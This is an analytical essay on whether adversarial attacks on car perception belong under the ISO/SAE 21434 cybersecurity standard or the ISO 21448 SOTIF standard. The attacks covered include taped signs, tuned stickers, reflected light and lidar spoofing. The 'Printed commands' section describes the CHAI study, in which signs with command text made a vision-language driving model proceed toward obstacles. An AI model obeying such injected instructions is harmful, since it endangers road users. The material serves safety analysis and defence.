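| Item | The camera, its software and the cruise control that uses the reading | No |
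| Asset and property | The speed limit value and its integrity | Yes, considerably: integrity has to mean accuracy |
| Damage scenario | The car speeds up in a 35 mph zone and hits a pedestrian | No |
| Impact | Severe, in the safety category | No |
| Threat scenario | An altered sign makes the camera report a false limit | Somewhat: the cause is outside the vehicle, and "compromise" has to include deception |
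| Attack path | Choose a sign, apply the tape, wait for a car that relies on its camera | Somewhat: the camera's view has to count as a way in |

The answer depends mostly on which asset the team identifies. According to 42how's *An Introduction to ISO/SAE 21434 Automotive Cybersecurity Standard (Part II)*, a trade site's guide, a threat scenario has to name the target asset, the property under attack and the action that leads to the damage. Once the team accepts that the speed limit value can lose its integrity, it can easily describe altering the sign as the action.

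The next step is to rate how feasible the attack is. *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (2023) sets out a scale on which an attack that takes little effort has high feasibility. A low total under the points system for time, expertise, inside knowledge, opportunity and equipment therefore means a more feasible attack.

Copying McAfee's trick takes a few minutes, some tape, public information and no expertise, and the sign stands unattended day and night. Every factor is at or near its least demanding level, so the total is near the minimum and the feasibility is high. The analyst might narrow the window of opportunity a little, because the trick works only on cars with that camera whose drivers use the feature, but this would hardly change the total. High feasibility and severe impact give a risk value of 5, the top of the scale.

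The feasibility rating depends on when the analyst makes it. Elapsed time includes the time needed to find the vulnerability, and McAfee's specialists had spent much of 18 months on this camera. An analyst who imagined the attack in 2018 could reasonably have assumed it would take months of expert work and rated its feasibility much lower. After publication, anyone could do it in an afternoon, although the cars had not changed. ISO/SAE 21434 allows for this by requiring manufacturers to keep collecting information and reassessing risks after development, but that helps only if the original analysis included the tape attack.

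Another approach that ISO/SAE 21434 suggests is to rate an attack by its vector, roughly how remotely the attacker can reach the target. The tape is hard to rate this way. The vandal has to be at the roadside but needs no connection to the car, so analysts could defend quite different ratings.

Not every sign alteration is easy to carry out as an attack. Hamon and Junklewitz (2023), in *Exploring the Feasibility of Physical Adversarial Attacks*, treat a sticker on a sign as a cybersecurity threat scenario, without arguing about the boundary with safety of the intended functionality, and examine how hard the attack is to carry out. They rebuilt a published method for generating adversarial patches, giving it full knowledge of the model under attack. When they simulated the same variations in viewing conditions as the original study, their patches fooled the model in about 75% of cases, close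 to the published 78%. With a different set of variations, the figure fell to 55%. In a further test, they changed the patch's angle and hue and the image's brightness, colour saturation and perspective. The success rate fell from 70% without these changes to 7% with all of them in the least favourable combination.

Hamon and Junklewitz then printed patches on ordinary office paper and stuck them on a real stop sign in a laboratory. A small change in the camera's angle could make the attack succeed or fail. They concluded that such attacks are not easy on real roads without significant resources and knowledge, and that this should lower the threat rating. They tested only one method on a simple model in limited time, and spent much of their effort rewriting incomplete research code, which has probably become easier since 2023. Even so, an optimised patch should get a lower feasibility rating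 than a strip of tape.

Hamon and Junklewitz mention that someone might get the same effect by modifying a sign at random, and a careless repair or graffiti also amounts to a random modification. The TARA ranking is therefore awkward, because the crude alterations that SOTIF engineers are most likely to discover anyway score highest, and the tuned patterns that need a real adversary score lower.

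The risk value also leaves out how many cars an attack can reach. Dede and colleagues rate the wider effects of an altered sign as low, because it affects only the cars that pass it, and those of a malicious update sent to a whole fleet as high. In the TARA, the sign would still have a higher risk value than the fleet attack if breaking into the manufacturer's servers were difficult enough. A security manager might reasonably find that absurd and prefer to leave taped signs out of the analysis. A strict definition of integrity allows this when assets are identified, and no later step would add the signs back, because every later step starts from the list of assets.

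### Tricking and breaking in

American lawyers have had the same argument about the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, the main federal criminal law against hacking. In *Is Tricking a Robot Hacking?*, Calo, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) asked whether the Act covers people who fool machine-learning systems. In one of their hypothetical cases, the founder of a driverless car company defaces stop signs near a competitor's plant so that the competitor's cars mistake them for speed limit signs, and someone is hurt.

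Among other things, the Act prohibits knowingly causing the transmission of "a program, information, code, or command" that intentionally damages a protected computer without authorisation. The defaced sign arguably transmits information to the car. Courts have interpreted "transmission" broadly when public safety was at stake, and in *United States v. Mitra* they applied it to a radio signal that jammed a police dispatch system. However, the founder did not bypass any security measure, and Calo and colleagues think it "feels like a stretch" to call a small change in the visible world a transmission. The car was also supposed to look at signs, so it is unclear what was unauthorised. Calo and colleagues cite the case of a gambler who found that pressing a video poker machine's buttons in a certain order made it pay out. The court accepted that the machine was a protected computer but refused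 to apply the Act because he had not circumvented anything. They consider the two sides about equally strong and the law unclear.

The difficulties are much the same as in ISO/SAE 21434. "Transmission" raises the problem of the interface, and "damage without authorisation" raises the problem of what the tape compromises. But there is good reason to read the engineering standard more broadly, because doing so only gives a manufacturer some extra analysis to do, whereas a broad reading of a criminal law can send people to prison. Calo and colleagues worry that a broad reading of the criminal law would also cover someone who wears make-up to avoid facial recognition, or researchers who test whether a product is safe.

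Calo kept to the distinction in a later press interview, which appears in Stanford CIS's *Hackers tricked a Tesla, and it's a sign of things to come*. He described the attacker as someone who understands how a model works and pushes it into doing the wrong thing, without "breaking into the system". Dede and colleagues, and later Hamon and Junklewitz, treated the same conduct as a cybersecurity matter because of the damage it can do, and did not ask whether it was a break-in.

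A manufacturer's duty doesn't have to depend on whether tricking a system counts as hacking. If it doesn't count, companies may have no legal obligation to make their products resistant to tricking, which Calo and colleagues regard as a serious gap. They suggest that the Federal Trade Commission, which already acts against companies with poor security, could treat inadequate resilience to known tricks as a separate kind of unfair practice, without deciding that tricking is hacking. A carmaker could likewise require its cruise control to withstand altered signs without first settling whether the person who altered them is an attacker. ISO/SAE 21434 neither prevents nor requires this. ISO/SAE notes only that coordination with other disciplines "can support" the analysis of specific risks.

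## Can the SOTIF process handle a trigger that someone chooses on purpose?

ISO/SAE 21434 lets a cybersecurity team leave the taped speed limit sign out of its analysis, so in practice the SOTIF team may have to handle it. There is a strong case for that anyway, because the camera makes the same mistake whoever put the tape there, and SOTIF methods are good at finding and correcting such mistakes. It is harder to show, at the end of the process, that the remaining risk is low enough to release the car. That usually requires an estimate of how often the dangerous condition occurs, and an attacker can change that frequency at will.

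### The same mistake without an attacker

In ISO 21448, a functional insufficiency belongs to the system or its specification, whatever triggers it. A camera that reads a 35 sign as 85 because of tape on the "3" will make the same error whether a vandal applied the tape or a road worker used it to cover a scratch. ISO lists lack of robustness to "sensor input variations" among its example causes of hazardous behaviour, and says such causes are particularly relevant to machine learning. Two inches of tape on a sign is a small variation in the camera's input. ISO also gives the "injection of potential triggering conditions" as an example of a test during development, so taping signs on a test track is ordinary SOTIF work.

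Such misreadings also happen without tampering. *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (2025) reports that image classifiers often misclassified a "Speed Limit 20" sign as a 70, an error as large as the one McAfee produced with tape. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), which tested sign recognition on in-car hardware, reports that the software labelled a decorative blue roadside board as a direction sign with 89% confidence.

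Carmakers warn their customers about similar errors. Honda's *Traffic Sign Recognition System Limitations* lists faded, bent, damaged and snow-covered signs, and says the system may display a limit above or below the real one, or a sign that does not exist. Kia's *Limitations of Intelligent Speed Limit Assist* adds signs attached to other vehicles and numbers on unrelated signs.

Sometimes the accidental and deliberate versions of a trigger are nearly identical. Jalopnik's *This Billboard That Confuses Tesla Autopilot Is A Good Reminder* describes how Andy Weedman's Model 3 kept braking hard on a stretch of road because a billboard reminding drivers to stop for school buses included a picture of a stop sign. *Split-Second ‘Phantom’ Images Can Fool Tesla’s Autopilot* reports that researchers at Ben Gurion University could stop a Tesla on purpose by flashing a stop sign on a digital billboard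 for less than half a second. In both cases the car treated a picture of a stop sign as a real one. Teaching the car to tell the two apart would probably solve much of both problems, although a very brief image may need a separate remedy.

Other innocent look-alikes have also misled cars. A Burger King logo made a Tesla slow down and stop (OECD, *Tesla Autopilot Mistakes Burger King Logo for Stop Sign*, 2020), and owners in the AI Incident Database reported that their cars had mistaken the sun for a red light. Sign maintainers also have little reason to separate vandalism from wear. *A VLM-Enhanced Framework for Comprehensive Traffic Sign Condition Assessment* (2026), which trains a model to find signs that need attention, lists graffiti, or "malicious defacement", along with fading, bending and overgrown branches.

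These examples support the SOTIF claim better for crude alterations than for finely tuned adversarial patches. But even with a patch, the insufficiency is in the perception model, which the SOTIF team is responsible for.

### A SOTIF study of sensor attacks

Shimizu, Suzuki and colleagues, most of them at Mitsubishi Electric, tried this approach in *Evaluation Framework for Performance Limitation of Autonomous Systems under Sensor Attack*. They applied the improvement cycle from the 2019 SOTIF specification to an example car with automatic emergency braking that uses radar, cameras and lidar.

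They used STPA (system-theoretic process analysis) to find scenarios. This method looks for accidents caused by how components interact, even when none of them has failed. They began with five safety constraints, including that the car must brake in time when the nearest object ahead is too close. They then identified 21 control actions that could break a constraint, such as braking too late, and derived 15 hazard scenarios from them. They considered attacks only after this step. They collected published attacks on the three sensors, including radar jamming, adversarial patches and lidar blinding, sorted them into 11 types and linked them to the causes in the hazard scenarios. This produced 102 attack scenarios.

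"Emergency braking does not work because a sensor misses the pedestrian" was already listed as an ordinary hazard before the attacks were considered, and the attacks added more ways for it to happen. This is good evidence that intent has little to do with the insufficiency.

The team then built a simulator and reported three evaluations, all with the same radar jamming attack. The simulated car drove at 25 km/h towards a pedestrian who stepped out from behind stationary vehicles, a scenario from Japan's consumer safety tests. With radar alone, the car was more likely to hit the pedestrian when the jammer was stronger or closer. In the second evaluation, with the jammer 30 metres away, the radar detected the pedestrian only when the car had almost reached them. When the braking system also used the camera, the car stopped safely.

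The third evaluation concerned the tracking software, which accepts an object as real once the sensors have detected it a set number of times within a set number of readings. Requiring two detections out of two led to fewer crashes under jamming than requiring nine out of twelve, but it sometimes made the car brake too early.

These results would help a design team choose a tracking rule and decide whether to add a camera, but they are narrow. Shimizu and colleagues take the first result as proof that the simulation is valid because it matched their expectations, but they did not compare the simulation with a real car. In the second evaluation, the camera compensated for the radar partly because the attacker did not interfere with the camera.

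The more important limit for release decisions is that each simulation ended in either a crash or a safe stop. The team could tell which combinations of jammer strength and distance would cause a crash, but not how often anyone would set up a jammer, so they could not judge whether the remaining risk was acceptable.

### Release depends on how often the trigger occurs

In *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, Putze, Westhofen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center examine ISO's arithmetic and quote its test for a system's response to known triggering conditions. The developers must show that the remaining risk is below their acceptance criteria, the limits they have set for acceptable risk, and that no known scenario could lead to an unreasonable risk for specific road users.

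An acceptance criterion is often a rate, such as a maximum number of injuries per hour of driving. In an annex, ISO shows how to turn it into a limit on the car's behaviour:

A = R × P(E) × P(C) × P(S)

Here A is the acceptable rate of a particular harm, and R is the rate of the hazardous behaviour that could cause it. P(E) is the probability that the behaviour occurs where it can hurt someone, P(C) that nobody regains control, and P(S) that the harm is as severe as assumed. The team estimates the three probabilities and solves for R. Putze and colleagues object that this calculation covers only one route to the harm and treats the probabilities as independent of the car. They suggest starting with the probability of meeting each triggering condition and the probability that the car then behaves dangerously, and adding up all the routes to the harm.

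A simplified version of their calculation shows what happens when someone chooses the trigger. The numbers in the table are illustrative. An "uncontrolled event" is a misreading that makes the car speed up and that the driver doesn't correct in time. Most such events would not injure anyone.

| Quantity | Natural trigger | One sticker on one sign |
|---|---|---|
| How often cars meet it | Once per million hours of driving | 2,000 equipped cars a day |
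| Probability that the camera misreads the sign | 1 in 2 | 1 in 2 |
| Probability that the driver does not correct it | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
| Uncontrolled events | 0.00000005 an hour (5 × 10⁻⁸) | 100 a day |

The camera and the drivers are equally good in both columns, and only the first row differs. At the natural rate, it would take two billion hours of driving to produce 100 uncontrolled events.

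A manufacturer might answer that it should average the risk over all its cars, because one sticker affects only one road. Suppose it has sold a million cars and each drives for an hour a day. The natural trigger then causes one uncontrolled event every 20 days. A sticker that stays up for a single day causes as many as the natural trigger does in about five and a half years. Stickers therefore account for most of the risk if people put up such a sticker more than once every five and a half years, but nobody has a reliable figure for how often they do.

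The example is simplified in ways that exaggerate the danger. Drivers who pass the sign every day would learn to expect the error, and someone would eventually complain and have the sign replaced. But these effects would have to be very large to close the gap between the two columns.

For a car that drives past the sticker, the trigger rate is no longer a property of the environment, because it depends on the car's own weaknesses. Snow doesn't fall more often on the signs that a particular camera reads badly in snow, but an attacker looks for alterations that the camera reads badly and puts them where many cars will pass. The values in the first two rows of the table therefore rise together. Putze and colleagues describe a milder version of this effect in ordinary traffic, where a car whose route planner prefers motorways will meet more trucks.

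Good figures are hard to get even for natural triggers. *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (2023) explains that engineers need new kinds of statistics for them, with agreed units, boundary values and ways of measuring, and that the conditions depend on one another. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) gives a method for checking whether a lidar detector performs well enough under each triggering condition, but the manufacturer still has to supply how often each condition occurs. For rain, the manufacturer can use weather records and data from its own cars. Records of past vandalism would be a poor guide to how often deliberate triggers will occur, because a trick that nobody used last year can become common once someone publishes it.

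### Why test driving cannot rule out an attack

The same annex shows how much testing a team needs to support a claimed rate. It assumes that hazardous behaviour occurs at random with a constant average rate R, which gives

τ = −ln(1 − α) / R

where τ is the number of hours the car must drive without a single instance of the behaviour, and α is the confidence the team wants. In the example, the natural trigger makes the car speed up wrongly 5 × 10⁻⁷ times an hour, before any correction by the driver. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than this, the team would need about six million hours without an instance.

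Few companies could drive that far before release, and Werling and colleagues call the attempt to prove safety by mileage alone the "approval trap". Even a company with unlimited time would learn little about attackers this way, because the formula gives a bound for roads like the ones the company tested on. Six million hours would include about six encounters with the natural trigger and almost certainly none with a patch that nobody had yet designed. A camera could complete all those hours without a failure and still be fooled every time by one particular sticker.

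The same difficulty is more severe for military engineers. *A perspective on civilian-to-defence research transfer to SDD* (2026) warns that validating a model only in normal conditions gives no evidence of how it behaves when an adversary is present.

BMW's method for reducing the amount of test data also weakens when there is an attacker, because it relies on the sensors failing independently. Werling and colleagues give an example with a camera, a lidar and a radar, where the car brakes if at least two of them detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, the camera never misses the pedestrian, the lidar misses once and the radar misses twice. If these failures are independent, the probability that the voting system misses a pedestrian is about 1 in 90,000. Showing this by testing the whole system would take about 100 times as much data.

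It is reasonable to assume at first that natural sensor failures are independent, since fog affects a camera and a radar very differently. That assumption fails if one person attacks two of the sensors at the same place and time. Redundancy still helps, because the attacker has to fool two sensors instead of one, as Shimizu and colleagues' jammed radar suggests. But engineers can no longer calculate how much it helps by multiplying the failure probabilities.

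### Fixes that an attacker can search around

Unlike snow on a road sign, an attacker can adapt when engineers improve a camera's ability to read obstructed signs. Even with accidental obstructions, a fix for one kind may not work for another. *Training A Neural Network For Partially Occluded Road Sign Identification* (2025) found that networks trained only on fully visible signs did poorly once something covered more than 50–60% of a sign. Adding artificial squares and stripes to the training images did not prepare the networks well enough for real conditions. They also needed photographs of signs that were really obstructed.

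Deliberate attacks make this worse. *Secure Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) reports that existing defences against patches of projected light work only if the designer knows the attack settings and the pattern in advance. In *ITPATCH*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024) drew patterns on signs in fluorescent ink, which an attacker can activate with invisible ultraviolet light when a chosen car approaches. The attack succeeded 98.31% of the time in low light, and 96.72% against five popular defences. Yan and Yin describe a continuing arms race in which defences that seem to work in tests fail once attackers know about them and adapt.

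An attacker still cannot necessarily defeat any car on demand. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), the first large-scale test of such attacks on commercial cars, used only stop signs and 25 mph signs, partly because those were the only two types for which earlier papers had shown that physical attacks carry over to models the attacker could not inspect. McAfee's 35 mph sign suggests that this list of sign types was incomplete, but it was short.

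In SOTIF terms, a fix moves one scenario from the known hazardous area to the known safe one. For natural triggers, the team can reasonably hope that the area of unknown hazards shrinks as fixes accumulate. It may shrink with an attacker too, but its size then matters less than whether the attacker can still find a hazard in it.

### Criteria that do not need a rate

A defender of the SOTIF claim can reply that ISO 21448 does not require anyone to calculate rates. Its definition of an acceptance criterion allows qualitative criteria, such as reducing risk as far as is reasonably practicable. Putze and colleagues confirm that none of the clauses they studied requires a team to quantify risk. They criticize the initial evaluation for leaving out exposure, but for deliberate triggers this omission is an advantage, because the team cannot drop the taped sign at the start for being rare.

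The requirement about specific road users also helps SOTIF handle a deliberate trigger. The average risk over a million cars may look acceptable, but a pedestrian at a crossing just beyond the taped sign is a specific road user, and the scenario has been known since McAfee's report. On this reading, the manufacturer has to act whatever the average is. But "unreasonable risk" depends partly on probability, so a manufacturer could argue that the risk to any one pedestrian is tiny until somebody applies the tape.

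Qualitative criteria can lead to good designs. ISO suggests judging how strongly a lane-keeping system may steer by comparing an unwanted intervention with a gust of side wind, which drivers are known to handle. By analogy, a team could require that a single sign never cause the cruise control to raise its speed by more than a driver can easily correct. Werling and colleagues describe a similar limit on steering force for a lane-keeping system, though they derive it under ISO 26262. Such limits work without information about who caused the error or how often it occurs.

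Checks made while the car is driving can work in the same way. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) lists deliberate attacks among the threats to perception, and gives as an example a rule that compares the car's braking distance with the laser-measured distance to an obstacle. The rule applies whether the camera missed the obstacle because of fog or an adversarial patch, although an attacker might also interfere with the laser.

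These designs depend heavily on the driver. Up to level 2, a driver assistance system can limit its own actions and rely on the driver to correct the remaining errors. From level 3 upwards, as Werling and colleagues explain, the driver is a much weaker fallback, so the perception system has to be right far more often. For these levels, ISO also suggests breaking down a numerical risk limit for the whole vehicle into performance requirements for its components, which reintroduces the rates.

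Another way to avoid estimating the trigger rate is to assume the trigger is always present. Czarnecki and Kuwajima calculate the probability of a hazardous scenario by multiplying the probability that its conditions are met by the probability that the car then behaves dangerously. A team can set the first probability to 1 and limit the second. In the illustrative example, allowing one uncontrolled event a year from a permanent sticker would require a probability of about 1.4 in a million each time a car passed, instead of 1 in 20. No current camera is likely to achieve that alone, so the team would probably need other measures, such as checking the reading against a map, which seems to be the right result.

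Worst-case guarantees for the perception model itself exist, but they are weak. Randomised smoothing, which Yan and Yin consider workable for large datasets, adds random noise to many copies of an image and combines the model's answers. If one answer wins clearly enough, then provably no change to the image below a certain size can overturn it. That size is usually small, and the method can distort the model's decisions. A strip of black tape changes a few pixels a great deal, so it may well fall outside the guarantee. Exact verification methods need too much computation for large models.

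A map check against tape costs little, and a team could hardly justify leaving it out. But ISO 21448 offers no way to decide how much protection is enough, such as whether a manufacturer must also defend against fluorescent ink. ISO/SAE 21434's feasibility rating at least gives a basis for that decision.

### Searching for failures before an attacker does

SOTIF teams can also search for failures deliberately, as an attacker would. Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein (2021), in *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving*, explain that nobody can fully specify what a perception system should do, so testing it is always incomplete. Such a search makes better use of a limited number of tests than driving around and waiting for failures.

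*Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) surveys the main techniques. In adaptive stress testing, a program repeatedly chooses disturbances that push the simulated car towards a failure, while keeping them as likely as possible under a model of normal conditions. Fuzzing changes the details of a scenario at random and keeps the changes that bring the car closer to a crash. Importance sampling simulates dangerous cases more often than they really occur and then corrects for the difference, so engineers need far fewer simulated miles to estimate a risk.

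*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) applied adaptive stress testing and a diffusion-based method to a commercial self-driving truck system for the first time. Both found rare failures where random simulation found none. The diffusion method needed more computation but found more varied and more likely failures. The researchers also grouped the patterns of sensor noise that led to failures and traced them to particular flaws in perception. A SOTIF team needs this analysis because it can do little with a list of crashes until it knows which flaws to correct.

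*Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) presents a method that predicts where a driving model is likely to go wrong and tests those situations intensively. It found about as many failures as simpler strategies, or more, with far fewer test runs, although ranking situations by how close the car came to other objects sometimes found more in total. The driving models it was tested on were research models rather than ones from a product.

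Other researchers tie the search directly to ISO 21448. In *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026), AI agents design layouts with obstructions, clutter and narrow passages for a simulated navigation system. When a layout makes the system break its safety limits, the framework flags an "area 3" (unknown and hazardous) scenario and records the result as evidence for a safety case. Yan and Yin note that researchers usually treat adversarial examples as a cybersecurity topic, but propose using them in SOTIF tests. They argue that patterns that fool a model on almost any image could stand in for bad weather and sensor failures, and say the idea has received too little attention.

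Most of these tools search for accidents rather than attacks. *A perspective on civilian-to-defence research transfer to SDD* rates search-based testing as fairly mature, but says that its validation has not yet covered jamming, spoofing or sensor denial. Adaptive stress testing favours likely disturbances by design, whereas an attacker's sticker need not resemble anything that occurs naturally. A SOTIF team could remove that preference, and the search would then find stickers and patches that would not occur on an ordinary road. But the probabilities from these methods depend on the model of normal conditions, so they are meaningless for a failure that only an attacker would cause.

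## Where does each kind of attack land?

Some perception failures can happen on any road, while others happen only if somebody arranges them, and this difference affects who should deal with them. A taped sign is near the accidental end of the range, and laser pulses that imitate a lidar's own echoes are near the deliberate end. A practical way to sort the attacks is by where the false information gets in. An attacker can alter the scene in front of a sensor, the light that reaches it, or the housing around it. An attacker can also counterfeit the signal a sensor is designed to receive, or send the car a false message from another vehicle or roadside equipment.

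Three questions help to place each attack. The first is whether weather, wear or chance could produce the same input. If so, SOTIF engineers have to deal with it anyway, and they may be able to estimate how often it occurs. The second is whether the input would also fool a careful human driver. If so, it is harder to argue that the car has an insufficiency, and the problem may be a matter for law enforcement. The third is whether the attacker touched part of the vehicle or addressed one of its interfaces. If so, the terms of ISO/SAE 21434 apply fairly directly. Neither standard states these questions in this form, but the first and third follow from the standards' definitions.

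Almost all the evidence comes from researchers. In USENIX's *VehicleSec '26 Technical Sessions* (2026), the programme of a vehicle security conference, André Weimerskirch of Block Harbor Cybersecurity describes confirmed incidents as still largely limited to vehicle theft and chip tuning (altering the engine's software). Many experiments use research models that no carmaker sells, and attacks can succeed at very different rates on production cars.

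### Stickers, patches and stripes

In 2018 Eykholt and colleagues published Robust Physical Perturbations (RP2), a sticker attack on road signs. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems*, explain that RP2 searches for a pattern that makes a classifier give a chosen wrong answer on average over many views of the sign, from different distances and angles and in different light. It confines the pattern to the sign's surface and penalises large changes and colours that a printer can't reproduce. A pattern that meets all these conditions is very unlikely to appear by accident.

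A year later, *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed the first successful physical attack of this kind on a commercial system. Printed speed limit signs, altered in ways people would find hard to notice, consistently fooled a production car's sign recognition in real driving.

Later tests on production cars were less alarming. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, researchers drove four recent cars from best-selling brands past altered stop signs and 25 mph signs on an empty rooftop car park. They reproduced three published sticker methods, including RP2, and tuned each on two research models. They tested 30 combinations of car, sign and sticker three times each. In 28, the car displayed the correct sign every time. In the other two, both on the same car, the stop sign never appeared on the display.

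The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with the average of 51.6% that the original papers reported for models their stickers were not tuned on. The researchers drove at 5 mph in bright sunshine and judged success by the car's display, so the results don't show how the cars would have driven.

This is probably partly because these cars remember signs. The researchers showed a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, hid it, waited for up to a minute and drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still treated the sign as present. A sticker meant to hide a sign from such a car has to work at every moment when the car might recognise the sign, whereas a false sign has to work only once.

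Suppose a car has five independent chances to read a sign and the attack works on each one half the time. A hiding attack then succeeds about 3% of the time (0.5⁵), and an attack that creates a false sign succeeds about 97% of the time. McAfee's tape falls somewhere in between, because the camera could read the same sign correctly at one moment and wrongly at the next. Remembering signs is an ordinary design choice, presumably made so that the car doesn't forget a sign when a passing truck blocks it, and deciding how that memory should work is SOTIF engineering.

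Whether random noise can do as much damage as a tuned pattern depends on the task. Chen and colleagues digitally altered recorded images and gave them to two models. The first, from Comma.ai's commercial driver assistance system openpilot, estimates the distance to the car ahead. When that car was within 20 metres, the strongest tuned pattern caused an average error of 34.45 metres, compared with 0.30 metres for random noise. The second was YOLOv8, a widely used object detector, which they set up to find stop signs. It found 63% of the signs under random noise and 84% under a tuned pattern made with the RP2 method.

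Chen and colleagues compare random noise to the effects of night, fog and rain. If that comparison holds, bad weather would reveal the stop sign detector's weakness but almost nothing about the error in openpilot's distance estimate. The figures also depend on how strong each disturbance was, and nobody has shown that the noise matches real fog.

Some misleading patterns need no tuning. University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes how black-and-white stripes mislead stereo cameras, which estimate distance by finding the same point in two images and measuring how far it has shifted. Points in a repeating pattern look alike, so the system can match the wrong ones. The researchers found the problem in conventional algorithms and in AI models, using simulations and a real vehicle at a test site. The university's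 announcement gives no success rates.

Sara Rampazzi, who led the research, points out that such errors "can also happen naturally", for example with a striped fence. She calls them a safety problem, but her team will present the study at a security conference in November. The team changed the algorithms and models to respond differently to repeated patterns, which should help whether a pattern is accidental or deliberate.

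A driver would read the taped sign and judge the distance to a fence correctly, and nobody has touched the car in either case. Tape and stripes therefore fit SOTIF well on all three questions. The tuned sticker fits less well because nothing like it occurs naturally.

### Printed commands

A sign can also mislead a car that reads it correctly. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) tested signs that give orders to driving systems built on vision-language models, which take in images and answer in words. One of these systems, DriveLM, prompts such a model with a series of questions about the scene and uses its written answers to choose an action. In the paper's main example, the car is waiting at a crossing while pedestrians walk past, and a sign tells it to proceed or turn left.

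An optimiser chose the sign's words and colours. On the images used for tuning, the sign made GPT-4o, the OpenAI model in this version of DriveLM, choose the attacker's action 81.8% of the time. On new images the rate was 81.9%, compared with 2.1% with no sign. InternVL2.5, a smaller open model, chose the attacker's action 51% of the time on new images, but it was also wrong 33% of the time with no sign.

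The researchers then printed the signs and photographed them through the camera of a robotic vehicle with a second vehicle blocking its path. The correct output was to stop, but GPT-4o's output was to proceed in 87.8% of cases with the sign on the obstacle and 92.5% with the sign beside it, compared with 4.3% without a sign. None of these tests involved a production car, and GPT-4o is now an old model, so newer ones may behave differently.

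In one case, the camera and text recognition both worked, but the model took the words "PROCEED ONWARD" to mean that it was safe to move. Its explanation had already identified the vehicle ahead and the risk of a collision if it moved forward.

Careful tuning mattered less than it did for stickers. In one example, a plain "Proceed" sign failed while the same word in different colours worked. But when Burbano and colleagues used their command phrases in plain colours such as black and white, GPT-4o still followed them 66% of the time, compared with 84% when they tuned the colours as well. A sign could therefore plausibly have this effect by accident, since roadsides are full of words meant for someone else, which a human driver would read and ignore. Signs in Spanish and Chinese also worked, so a bystander might not understand the command.

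The attacker in this study doesn't touch the vehicle or break into its software, but the words are an instruction to the driving system, unlike tape on a sign.

### Light that misleads a camera

Some attacks change only the lighting. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) describes an experiment in which Hsiao and colleagues used a round mirror to reflect sunlight onto a 30 km/h sign, causing a classifier to identify it as an 80 km/h sign. Other researchers produced similar errors with shadows. A window could reflect the same light by accident, or a tree could cast the same shade, and a driver would still read the sign correctly, so these attacks belong in the same category as tape and stripes.

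Projected images and screens are harder to classify. The Ben Gurion researchers fooled a production Tesla by flashing a stop sign on a billboard. According to Gupta and Passerone, attackers could also display false pedestrians, vehicles or speed limits to make a car brake hard or speed. When the University of Florida team projected a checkerboard onto the back of a vehicle, the perception system underestimated the distance to part of that vehicle by enough to trigger a response such as automatic braking.

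Other tricks depend on differences between a camera and an eye. Many cameras record an image line by line, so a lamp that flickers too fast for people to notice can leave stripes across the picture. Gupta and Passerone report that Guo and colleagues used LEDs this way to make sign recognition fail consistently while people saw nothing unusual. They also describe reflective patches that look harmless by day but mislead a camera at night, when the car's headlights strike them.

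*Invisible Reflections* describes an attack that bounces infrared laser light off the sign into the camera. It works on cameras that have no infrared filter. People cannot see the light, so a driver supervising the car sees an ordinary sign and has no warning that the camera is recording something else.

The three questions give mixed answers for these invisible attacks. The attacks have only weak accidental counterparts, although ordinary LED lamps also flicker. They don't fool a human driver. The attacker touches nothing, but chooses a kind of light because the camera reacts to it and people don't, which is fairly close to addressing the camera directly. However, a missing infrared filter is clearly a performance limit in the sense of ISO 21448, and SOTIF engineers could decide to fit one without knowing anything about attackers.

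### Counterfeit signals

A lidar measures distance by timing how long its laser pulses take to return. An attacker who fires suitable pulses at it can create returns from objects that don't exist. If the car also has a camera, the software can reject a false object when the camera image shows nothing there.

Duke University's *WARNING* (2022) describes an attack that gets around this check and makes a nearby object seem closer or farther away than it is. The attack places false lidar points along the camera's line of sight to a real vehicle. A single camera measures distance poorly, so its image of that vehicle is consistent with the false points. Gupta and Passerone call this the frustum attack and report that its inventors evaluated it on three lidar-only designs and five models that combine lidar with a camera.

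The Duke researchers suggested that cars might need three-dimensional cameras or data from nearby cars to be fully protected, but the University of Florida's stripes mislead stereo cameras, and attackers can falsify the data that cars share. *SoK* (2026), a review of attacks on perception, concludes more generally that as cars combine more sensors for robustness, attackers exploit that redundancy. It supports this with a simulation that combines infrared light and false lidar signals, which is weaker evidence than a test on a vehicle.

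Attackers can also hide real objects from a lidar. Laser Focus World's *LiDAR sensors have fixable security vulnerability* explains that lidars receive noisy signals in real conditions, so they usually prioritize the first or strongest return and filter out returns that arrive too soon. If an attacker sends false near returns, the sensor keeps those and discards the genuine return from a pedestrian farther away. It then filters out the false returns too, so it neither detects the pedestrian nor reports anything unusual.

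This behaviour follows from a rule that the designers chose for good reasons, so a SOTIF engineer could call the rule an insufficiency of specification. But the attacker exposes it by transmitting to the car's receiver, and a driver sees nothing. Stray reflections and other cars' lidars may add a few false points, but they are very unlikely to produce a convincing vehicle in the right place. Integrity can keep its usual meaning of freedom from tampering here, unlike in the case of the tape, because the attacker inserts data into the stream that the sensor measures. Counterfeit pulses therefore fit ISO/SAE 21434 well.

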